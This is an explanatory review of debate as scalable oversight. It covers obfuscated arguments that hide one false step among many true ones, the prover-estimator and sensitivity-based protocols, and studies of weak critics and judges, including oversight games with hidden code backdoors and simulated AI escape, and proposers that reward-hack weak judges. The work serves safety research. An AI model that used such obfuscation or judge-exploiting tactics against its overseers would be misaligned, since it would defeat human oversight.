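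Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can hide a single false step among any number of true ones. Suppose F is false. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the implication is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, but the implication counts as true because its premise is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, and anyone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one.

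To defend a claim P, the debater picks another uncertain statement B and claims "B implies P" and "if B implies P, then P". Both are true if P is true, and exactly one is false if P is false. Repeating this for every claim doubles the number of claims each round without adding a second false one. If the first claim is false, ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

### Why the honest reply is not enough

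Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them faulty, and the critic can ask the judge to check 10. A critic that picks steps at random will find the faulty one 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, every step the judge checks is correct, and the critic can honestly say only that there is a flaw somewhere.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is flawed but an honest critic can't locate it, the critic can say only that there is a flaw somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument of the same length. If the judge initially thinks the argument is as likely to be sound as flawed, then checking ten random steps and finding them all correct raises the probability that it is sound to only 50.25%. To have an even chance of finding the flaw, the judge would need to check 500 steps.

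The critic might instead try to convince the judge that a flaw in this particular argument would be hard to find, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano give an example where that could work. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that this is wrong, but if it could always tell which range to dispute, it would find a factor after about a thousand halvings, and there is no known fast way to find one on an ordinary computer. The honest debater can still point out that checking a proof that the primality test works is far easier than checking a search through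 all possible factors.

The physics arguments offered no such contrast, because the honest ones were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments that each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favor the honest side. An expert may sense that an argument is needlessly messy, but that sense comes from solving many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson during a debate. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, according to a reply to a reader who asked. Their claim that honest and dishonest arguments look alike therefore rests on their own examples, although the logical construction shows that the problem is possible in principle.

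### Why penalizing long arguments also rejects sound ones

A cautious judge could treat every long argument as suspect. Suppose that when the checks find no flaw, the judge still upholds the critic's general objection with probability *u*. It then accepts a share 1 − *u* of sound arguments and 0.99(1 − *u*) of flawed ones. If *u* is zero, it accepts 100% of sound arguments and 99% of flawed ones. If *u* is one half, it accepts 50% and 49.5%, and if *u* is one, it rejects all long arguments. A stricter judge accepts fewer flawed arguments, but it also shrinks the proposer's already tiny reward for being right.

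The sound arguments lost this way may include many of the important ones. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in any reasonable time. The experts' own reasoning is short because they rely on concepts and experience the layperson lacks. Spelling all of that out can produce an argument so long that even the experts couldn't find an error if it contained one.

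Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computation can establish little more than they could by writing out a complete argument for someone to check. Doubly-efficient debate works within that limit by having the proposer write out every step.

A long argument can still be checked if it takes many faults to overturn the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument remains true unless at least 200 steps are faulty. If the conclusion is false, checking ten steps at random will find a fault about 89% of the time.

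### Giving the critic a forecast to make

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use this difference to design a protocol that doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. Three of them first published it in 2025. The critic, which they call the estimator, says how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the proposer has to show where those estimates are wrong. A debate runs as follows:

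1. The proposer says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. The protocol draws "true" or "false" with that probability, and the proposer earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The proposer says whether the latest estimate is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. This also fixes the probability of each subclaim by itself, its *marginal* probability.
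4. The protocol draws one combination at random from those probabilities and works out whether the claim would be true. On average, this shows whether the new estimates agree with the old one. The proposer gains if they differ in the direction it named, and loses if they differ in the opposite direction.
5. The proposer picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with larger rewards.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, a human judges it. The proposer gains or loses according to how far the estimate was off and whether it named the right direction.

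Whatever the proposer gains, the estimator loses.

Suppose the flawed argument of 1,000 steps is arranged in three levels, with ten subclaims at each split. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. It then forecasts that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. If a human judged the subclaims at this point, a proposer that called one of these estimates too low would gain 0.1 in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth case the subclaim would be false, and the proposer would lose 0.9. Its average reward is

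0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The same is true further down, where the estimates rise to 99% and then 99.9%. The critic's vague reply has become a forecast that can be scored under the rules, and the proposer can't beat that forecast unless it knows something about where the flaw is.

### Stable and unstable arguments

For the protocol to be useful, a sound argument has to earn more than that. Whether it does depends on how the truth of the main claim depends on the subclaims. Let z be the list of correct true-or-false answers to the subclaims, and let M(z) be the answer to the main claim that follows from them. The split is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε > 0 and every random list z′ in which each individual answer differs from the one in z with probability at most ε,

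P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε.

In other words, if no subclaim has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, the main claim has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, even if the errors are coordinated in the most damaging way. The argument is more robust when ρ is smaller. The condition has to hold at every split the debate might reach.

As an example of a stable case, suppose a proposer claims that most of 90 studies show a drug to be effective, and 60 of them do. Overturning that majority takes errors in 15 of the 60. An adversary trying to keep each study's chance of error low would pick the 15 at random. Each of the 60 studies is then wrong with probability 1/4, and the proposer's claim is always false, so ρ is 4.

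A claim that depends on ten subclaims all being true is much less stable. The adversary needs to falsify only one. If it picks that one at random, the main claim always fails, but each subclaim has only a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 10. If a single split had 1,000 required subclaims, ρ would be 1,000.

This definition replaced an earlier one after three researchers who had joined the project found an error in the main theorem. The earlier definition used the conditional probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, while the corrected one uses marginal probabilities.

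### What the protocol guarantees

The theorem has two halves. *Completeness* covers a proposer that can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable argument. In a debate with d levels of splitting, its average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. *Soundness* covers every other proposer. For any strategy the proposer might use, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

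(share of correct answers) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more. A proposer that is right 70% of the time therefore gets at most about 70% of an honest proposer's guaranteed reward. Soundness doesn't require stability, so obfuscating doesn't help a dishonest proposer.

Instability instead lowers the reward for honest proposers. With ρ set to 4 and three levels, a stable, honest argument earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. Now consider a *sound* chain of 1,000 steps, all of them necessary. A dishonest estimator can give the main claim a probability of 0 and repeat the forecasts of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. These agree with one another at every level, so the proposer earns nothing from the consistency checks. Its only reward is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, which it receives when the human confirms the last step. This is about a quarter of the minimum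 for a stable argument, and close to the zero that the flawed chain earns.

If ρ were raised to 10, the guarantee would cover the sound chain again. But the guaranteed reward would fall to 1/10,000, and training would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal, about as many as there are steps in the argument.

When a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as the safe choice, because the protocol can't distinguish such a claim from a false one. The proposer needs only one stable argument, and training should push it to look for one. For mathematics, where a single bad step ruins a proof, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can verify and leaving less exact claims to debate.

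How much this achieves depends on how many true claims have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) note in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that one exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claim, but someone must then establish that the evidence is independent. In the discussion below their post, Barnes praised the theorem but said that it doesn't solve the examples in her original report. She had always seen the problem as how to get a judge to accept sound arguments, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought it plausible, though, that her debaters could have found more robust arguments by using more independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed that the protocol shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.

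The soundness half also shows only that a good estimator exists, and leaves open whether training would find it. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, which nobody could do in practice. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a split. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only for splits into few subclaims.

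A weaker critic has a more basic problem, because it lacks the access that the proof gives its estimator, which can run the proposer's own strategy and so use whatever the proposer knows. In the example, a proposer that knew the faulty step when the critic didn't could always pick a different subclaim and collect the 0.1. Irving said in the same discussion that the guarantee requires the critic to know what the proposer knows, so it fails when the proposer is a stronger or very different model.

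### Rejecting fragile arguments outright

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. The critic then calculates the smallest ρ for which the split would be stable if those answers were right, which is called *fractional block sensitivity* in the theory of computation. If this value exceeds a fixed limit, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last one.

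Suppose the proposer lists 60 of the 90 studies as supporting the drug, but the claim that a majority support it is false. At least 15 of the 60 are then listed wrongly, so a random draw from them hits a false subclaim at least one time in four. If the claim about each study rests on similar evidence, and so on for three levels, a single run exposes the false answer at least one time in 64 (4³). An honest proposer with a stable argument never loses, so the developer can repeat the debate and reject the answer after a single loss. About 300 runs expose a false answer 99% of the time, while an exhaustive check would take 729,000 judgments. If the proposer had claimed that 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, one error could overturn the majority, and the critic would win by showing that the argument is too fragile.

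This improves on prover-estimator debate, whose soundness result limits only the proposer's average reward over many questions, so a false answer to one particular question might still do well. The new guarantee is *worst-case*, meaning it holds for each question separately. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, the best choice for either side whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the proposer's strategy, so training would have to give the estimator time to adapt after each change to the proposer.

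The critic also only has to work out how the subclaims combine, not which of them are false, so the new protocol is much better suited to a critic that is weaker than the proposer. However, it requires one human judgment for each run that reaches the last level. Everyone must also agree in advance on how subclaims support a claim, for instance that a majority of studies is enough, and someone has to check that each split follows that rule.

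Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better under their assumptions. An ordinary result of this kind shows that some problems in a class are expensive. Theirs applies to each argument individually, which is why they call their protocol *instance optimal*. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then any method that reaches the right verdict with probability 1 − ε needs at least

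(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

human judgments. With ρ at 4, three levels and 90% reliability, that is at least 52 judgments, and the new protocol needs about 147. For the chain of 1,000 necessary steps, the minimum is 800. Changing the rules of debate can't avoid this cost, which helps explain why Barnes and Christiano couldn't find a fix.

The result depends on treating human judgment as a black box, so that the only way to learn whether a step would pass is to ask a person. A critic that has learned where errors tend to occur has a better chance of finding the flaw. Barnes hopes for a protocol that could use such knowledge by recognizing when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one, but nobody has shown how to build it.

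### Obfuscation in trained language models

The clearest documented cases come from people who built obfuscated arguments deliberately. Obfuscation by trained language models is still better described as a prediction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training may well lead to it, since it arose in the human debates without anyone planning it. Irving said in 2025 that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect the problem, so not finding it in those experiments is weak evidence that models don't obfuscate.

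In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate about the long stories in QuALITY. The proposer and the estimator both started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. During training, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the proposer's behavior hardly changed. The proposer's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better.

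Guan and Hou attribute the failures to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what a model can learn in training, not just to scale. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models were small and the debates short. They also didn't measure obfuscation, and a proposer that learns almost nothing has had little chance to discover it. They say their results don't refute the theory.

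Elasky and colleagues argue that obfuscation doesn't directly apply to their format, in which a critic agrees or disagrees with a proposed answer. They say the theoretical analysis assumes a single argument and rebuttal, along with particular gaps in computing power, and that their debates have neither. The first point misdescribes the problem, which arises when debaters keep splitting an argument over many rounds. A better reason is that, in their tasks, a critic can refute a program with one input that produces the wrong output, without finding the mistake in the proposer's explanation. A research plan or a forecast usually has no such test, so the judge has to rely much more on the argument itself.

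## When the critic is weaker than the proposer

When the proposer is a company's most capable model, the company can use a second copy as the critic, but the copy may share the proposer's blind spots. A company that doesn't trust the proposer also has little reason to trust a copy of it. An older or smaller model may be more trustworthy, but it will be weaker than the proposer and may miss flaws that a copy would find.

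### Why a weaker critic might be enough

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing one, but how much easier depends on the task. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI language models trained both to answer questions and to criticize answers. One of the test tasks was 3-SAT, in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding such a setting may take a long search, but a critic only has to read down the list and name one condition that fails. Another task was addition, where the critic has to redo at least part of the sum to name a wrong digit, so it needs nearly the same skill as the proposer.

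A critic can also be useful without being very good. People rated the critiques from Saunders and colleagues' best model as clearly less helpful than human ones. Yet when writers hid a flaw in a summary, readers who saw eight of the model's critiques found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers working alone. The critic only had to notice some things that the readers missed, so it could help without being better than them overall.

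Some questions have no such shortcut. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. Judging a proposal means answering difficult economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change.

### Stronger models make subtler mistakes

In the 2022 experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the main task was to summarize one aspect of a text. Human readers found something to criticize in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but in fewer than 70% of the strongest models'. The researchers then paired critics and summarizers of different sizes, using only summaries in which people had found a flaw. Larger critics wrote helpful critiques more often, but larger models' summaries were harder to criticize. A small critic facing a large proposer therefore has both disadvantages.

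When each model criticized its own summaries, the larger models still did better, because their skill at criticism grew faster than the difficulty of criticizing their answers. This trend favors debate between equals, but it doesn't help a critic that stays the same size while the proposer grows. The models had also learned by imitating human examples, and Saunders and colleagues didn't know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning.

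Newer models show the same pattern. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had every model judge the others' solutions. As the model writing the solutions got stronger, the verifiers rejected far fewer of its wrong answers. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how often verifiers caught wrong answers, so it doesn't explain the drop. Stronger models probably avoid the mistakes that are easy to notice, which makes their remaining errors harder to catch.

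A somewhat better critic may not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o was little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at filtering out wrong answers from strong solvers, and on very easy or very hard problems.

Difficult proofs are an especially demanding test. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for *Hard2Verify*. Mathematical experts marked all 1,860 steps, and 29 models then tried to find the errors. *Hard2Verify* reports the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean of each verifier's success rates on flawed and on sound solutions. The rates in the table below are calculated from these means. For the two better verifiers, the means don't show which rate belongs to the flawed solutions, so the table gives limits.

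| Verifier | Flawed solutions it rejected | Flawed solutions in which it named the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-20B | at least 77% | at most 52% |
| GPT-5 | at least 86% | at most 79% |

Size is a poor guide to a critic's ability. gpt-oss-20B rejected most of the flawed solutions, while a Llama model more than three times its size accepted nearly everything. A small critic can therefore often detect a flawed proof from a much stronger model.

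Finding the error is harder, and debate depends on it because the judge needs something specific to check. In the earlier invented example, flawed answers earned more reward than sound ones when the critic found fewer than one flaw in seven. GPT-4.1, at 12%, would be slightly below that limit. It might do better in a real debate, where naming a later error could be enough. But Elasky and colleagues found that even a critic that finds flaws is of little use unless it is also better than the judge at telling sound answers from flawed ones.

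Saunders and colleagues had already seen a similar gap. They tested two ways for models to choose the better of two summaries. In one, the model estimated whether each summary contained a flaw. In the other, it wrote critiques for people to rate. The estimates led to better choices, and the difference didn't shrink as the models grew. Models may therefore be able to detect some flaws that never appear in their critiques.

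### Debate as a rated game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how oversight weakens as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees widens. They turned four kinds of oversight into games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, and gave every model an Elo rating in each role. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives each player's chance of winning. Equal ratings mean even odds, and a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven.

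Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using its score on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human preference. This let them estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Ratings as general ability rises | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
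| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Both improve, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | Both improve, the attacker faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | The overseer improves, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is only 1.7 points above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. It appears far higher than the rates for the other three games, but random play almost never wins those. As the capability gap grows, the estimated success rates generally fall, and debate's levels off at about 50%.

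The tested models scored between 1103 and 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of only 274 points, so every estimate for a 400-point gap extends a fitted line beyond the data. The estimates also allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one that then checks the next, and assume the best number of links for each game.

The debate game used by Engels and colleagues doesn't test a weak critic, because the stronger model supplied the debaters and the overseer was the judge. They expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat, since greater skill helps the honest debater as well as the dishonest one. If the critic were weaker than the proposer, the two sides would no longer be evenly matched, so we can't assume the ratings would stay flat.

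Backdoor Code is closer to that situation. One model hides a fault in a working program, and another inspects the program without seeing the comments. Within the tested range, even the strongest attackers won no more than about half their games against the weakest inspectors. Stronger attackers built working backdoors more often, but inspectors were just as likely to notice those backdoors. This is mildly encouraging for weak critics, but Engels and colleagues only prompted the attackers and didn't train them to exploit the inspectors' mistakes.

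### When only the proposer has practiced

A critic can also fall behind a proposer of equal ability if only the proposer has learned what persuades the judge. Training against a frozen critic creates this kind of gap. The scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, working with outside researchers, imitated it in 2026 with best-of-N sampling, which let them apply different amounts of pressure to each side:

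1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution. In some runs it also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each exchange and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
3. Each solution receives an average score that gives more weight to the most damaging critiques. A larger N for the critic increases this weight.
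4. The procedure then favors the solutions with the highest scores, more strongly as the proposer's N increases.
5. An answer key shows how often the chosen solution is correct.

If the 50 solutions are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, best-of-n picks the one at rank i with probability

(i/50)^n − ((i − 1)/50)^n.

With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance. With n = 20, the top solution has a 33% chance, and most of the remaining probability goes to the solutions ranked just below it.

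The main tests used ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Without a critic, raising the proposer's N from 1 to 20 increased its win rate but lowered its accuracy, because the judge was rewarding wrong programs that looked right. Adding a critic that didn't use best-of-N selection removed this effect, lowering the win rate and raising accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Using best-of-10 for the critic or the rebuttal made almost no further difference.

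The wider experiment covered 28 questions, and the other tasks gave mixed results. On ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone improved accuracy by about 20 points, so a weak judge doesn't always push the proposer toward wrong answers. On proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof, adding a critic improved results, but adding a rebuttal made them worse. Letting the proposer think longer helped more than debate did on those proofs, but not on the other two tasks.

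### What ten problems can show

The gain from adding a critic on the programming problems is fairly credible, because Arcadia Alignment saw the same broad pattern with other debaters and judges. The general trends were also similar on a second set of 30 questions, chosen at random from those Sonnet sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

The lack of any clear gain from optimizing the critic is much weaker evidence. Suppose that optimizing the critic raises accuracy by 5 percentage points on average, but the effect varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten problems, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the experiment would probably miss the gain. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 60 problems, or $30,000 at Arcadia Alignment's cost of roughly $500 a problem for the debaters. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats the value of critic optimization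 as an open question.

The average also hides differences between problems. In five of the ten, stronger critiques helped because they more often included a counterexample, an input for which the program gives the wrong output. In one of these problems, a random walk starts at the center of a tree with N arms, each M steps long, and the program has to calculate the average number of moves needed to visit every point. The proposer used the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gives the right answer for the sample case it had checked.

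In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, found that the formula matched its own results each time, and still insisted that the formula was wrong. The judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. That estimate fell to zero after a stronger critique argued that the true average for two arms of length one is 4, while the formula gives 6.

Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, and the formula is wrong for that case. But the critic's calculation is also wrong. The true average is 5, because the walk needs one move to reach the end of the first arm and, on average, four more to reach the end of the other. The critic could have used the same bad calculation to attack a correct formula. A critic at the limit of its ability may therefore find real errors and invent false ones in much the same way.

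On another problem, even the best-of-10 critic couldn't produce a counterexample. The proposer had used a search method that works only if costs fall steadily and then rise, and the critic pointed out that these costs might not behave that way. Both inputs the critic worked through supported the proposer's solution, so it could only say that some longer case could go wrong. Optimizing the critic reduced accuracy on this problem.

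The experiment may understate what a critic can do, because Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money. So the critic began listing flaws before working out whether they were real, and often had to withdraw some of them. By the time it reached a real flaw, the judge had reason to doubt the critic.

A quick follow-up analysis posted with the results found a large benefit from averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques. Choosing the most damaging critiques added little, except on the programming problems with rebuttals. If this result holds up, a developer with a weak critic might gain more by running it several times than by training it to write more damaging critiques.

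Best-of-N also misses some forms of reward hacking. It chooses among solutions to one problem at a time, while reinforcement learning can train the proposer to use one trick that fools the judge on every problem. An unpracticed critic that succeeds against best-of-20 may still fail against a fully trained proposer.

### How partial checking can make things worse

A weak critic that can't find the decisive flaw may still verify smaller points. But a small experiment in 2026 found that a few such checks could harm the judge's decision rather than help it.

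The experiment used 106 questions about three fictional continents. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one honest and one dishonest, debated each question and could read the full descriptions of the continents. The judge couldn't, but in most conditions it could use another model with access to the text to check whether particular statements were true. The judge's size and the number of checks varied, while the debaters were always equally capable. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

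| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

With two checks, the larger judge's errors rose from about 6 in 318 debates to about 30. In roughly 60% of the cases where checking turned a right verdict wrong, this judge had asked about a true or nearly true claim from the honest debater, and the fact-checker had rejected it. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The fact-checker answered no, when it should have answered that the text didn't address the point, and the judge counted this against the honest debater.

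The smaller judge usually failed in another way: it asked whether an irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater was true, learned that it was, and concluded that the dishonest side had the better case. Both sides can state true facts, so confirming one is weak evidence of who is right. A judge that checks only a few points needs to choose the ones the answer depends on, which is difficult if it doesn't understand the subject well.

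These results don't support a precise rule about how many checks are enough. The smaller judge's increase after one check could be due to chance. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, and a judge with a true error rate of 1.9% would get all 39 right nearly half the time. Some of the harm came from the fact-checker's mistakes, which a better fact-checker might avoid.

The same problem could arise with a weak critic that objects only to what it can check, because the judge might treat its silence on the difficult parts as approval. A trained proposer could learn to exploit this by surrounding one bad step with many claims that are true and easy to verify. The experiment didn't test that, because its debaters had no training and its fact-checker took no side.

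### Weak critics that help strong models

Weak critics have had clearer success when the stronger model's task is to use their advice. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* by Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker one comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic doesn't need the solution, and its comment may be no more than a suggestion that a condition is missing or a boundary case needs checking.

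Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions when it had a critic with 3.8 billion parameters, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that could solve 40% by itself helped a model that could solve 72% get two more right. Part of these gains may come from having a second attempt. Jin and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't test the strong model revising its answers without a critique.

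When Phi-4 had four attempts at each science question, it found the right answer at least once on 74.7% of questions without critiques. This rose to 80.3% when it was given a critique that had previously turned a wrong answer into a right one. It fell to 68.2% with a critique that had done the opposite, so a misleading critique was worse than none, even for a model that was trying to cooperate.

Jin and colleagues therefore used a critique in training only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a separate check for relevance and usefulness. The correctness test alone would have let through useless comments on answers that were already right. They then trained the strong model to behave the same way without a critique as it had with one.

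In the instruction-following test, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, and most of the gain remained at the end of training. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% and then fell to 39.3%, so the peak overstates the science result.

These critiques are reliable mainly because an answer key was used to filter them, and a developer has no such key for questions that nobody can check. The method also relies on a proposer that uses criticism to improve its answer. If a critic vaguely suggests that a case is missing, a cooperative model can look for the case and fix the mistake. A proposer rewarded for winning a debate has an incentive to deny that anything is missing, so the critic would have to find the case itself.

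## When a weak judge makes use of a critique

Finding a flaw helps only if the judge acts on it. Early evidence that judges do came from tasks where they couldn't see the source text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had judges choose between two answers without seeing the story. Without a debate, model judges chose correctly 48% of the time and human judges 60%. After a debate, models reached 76% and humans 88%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also reported that debate helped human judges who couldn't see the source text.

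Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate helped less when the judge could see everything. It still beat consultancy in which the consultant was assigned a side, but it did little better than letting the judge answer alone. Accuracy could even fall when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Judges did tend to be more accurate when the debaters were more capable.

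### A critic that is free to agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which a critique helps a judge that already sees the problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A debate ran as follows:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic, a copy of the same model, reads it and declares whether it agrees, with its reasons.
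3. Both speak in two further rounds. They speak simultaneously, and neither may change its position.
4. The judge, a weaker model from the same developer, decides whether the solution is correct.

The main baseline was open consultancy. Hidden tests or an exact answer grid settled which solutions were right.

The table compares the judge's performance in consultancy and debate. The percentages are calculated from the researchers' counts of right and wrong verdicts. The last column gives the advantage of being right, which is the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones.

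| Debaters / judge | Task | Macro-F1 | Wrong answers accepted | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.77 → 0.91 | 49% → 22% | 50 → 78 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 → 0.77 | 70% → 47% | 26 → 52 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.69 → 0.83 | 61% → 33% | 34 → 62 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.78 → 0.79 | 42% → 42% | 52 → 53 points |
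| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 → 0.74 | 38% → 43% | 46 → 46 points |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for the Gemini, Opus and larger Qwen pairs, but the larger Qwen pair gained only 7 points in a rerun with a simpler prompt. The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairs showed no measurable gain, although the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 3 points or less. The Gemini and Opus gains are also uncertain because there were only 120 puzzles, and could be anywhere from 6 to about 25 points.

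Elasky and colleagues report that acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points on the three pairs that benefited. Those figures are shares of all problems, including the ones the proposer solved. As a share of wrong answers alone, acceptance fell by 23 to 28 points, but between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers were still accepted.

One programming problem shows how a critique can help. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the root, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below n. When the larger Qwen pair's judge saw only the program, it traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then made its own test, with three nodes and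 a requested total of 3. It found that a three-node tree has a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and rejected the program.

### What makes an advantage usable

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairs by what they call a *usable advantage*. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone. The judge must also check the critic's objection as a claim rather than summarize it as testimony.

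The next table compares the macro-F1 scores of the judge and the critic. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict, first in the formats without a critic and then in those with one.

| Debaters / judge | Judge, solution only | Critic | Judge after debate | Verdicts with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 78–88% → 91–100% |
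| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 98–100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 94–99% → 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 67–82% → 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 61–67% → 25–53% |

A judge gains from following a critic only if the critic classifies solutions more accurately than the judge does alone. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at solving problems, but that gap isn't enough to show that debate will work, because it doesn't account for the judge's own accuracy. It only measures how much the critic improves on approving every solution, which would be right as often as the proposer is. The gpt-oss debater solved 68% of the problems and, as a critic, classified 80% of solutions correctly. Its judge classified 83% correctly without help, so it had nothing to gain by following the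 critic.

In Elasky and colleagues' results, the gap between checking and solving was larger for the pairs that benefited from debate (16 to 28 points) than for the others (11 to 12), although they conclude that this gap doesn't predict where debate helps. Five pairs are too few to show whether the gap or the comparison between critic and judge is the better predictor, but the comparison has the clearer rationale.

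The gpt-oss judge's checking fell sharply. On one problem, the critic objected that the program printed 0 for the input n = 0, where the right answer is 1. The program actually printed 4, so it did fail, though not in the way the critic described. The judge drew up a table of test cases, claimed that the code had a special rule for n = 0, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Running the code on that input would have exposed the bug despite the critic's mistake.

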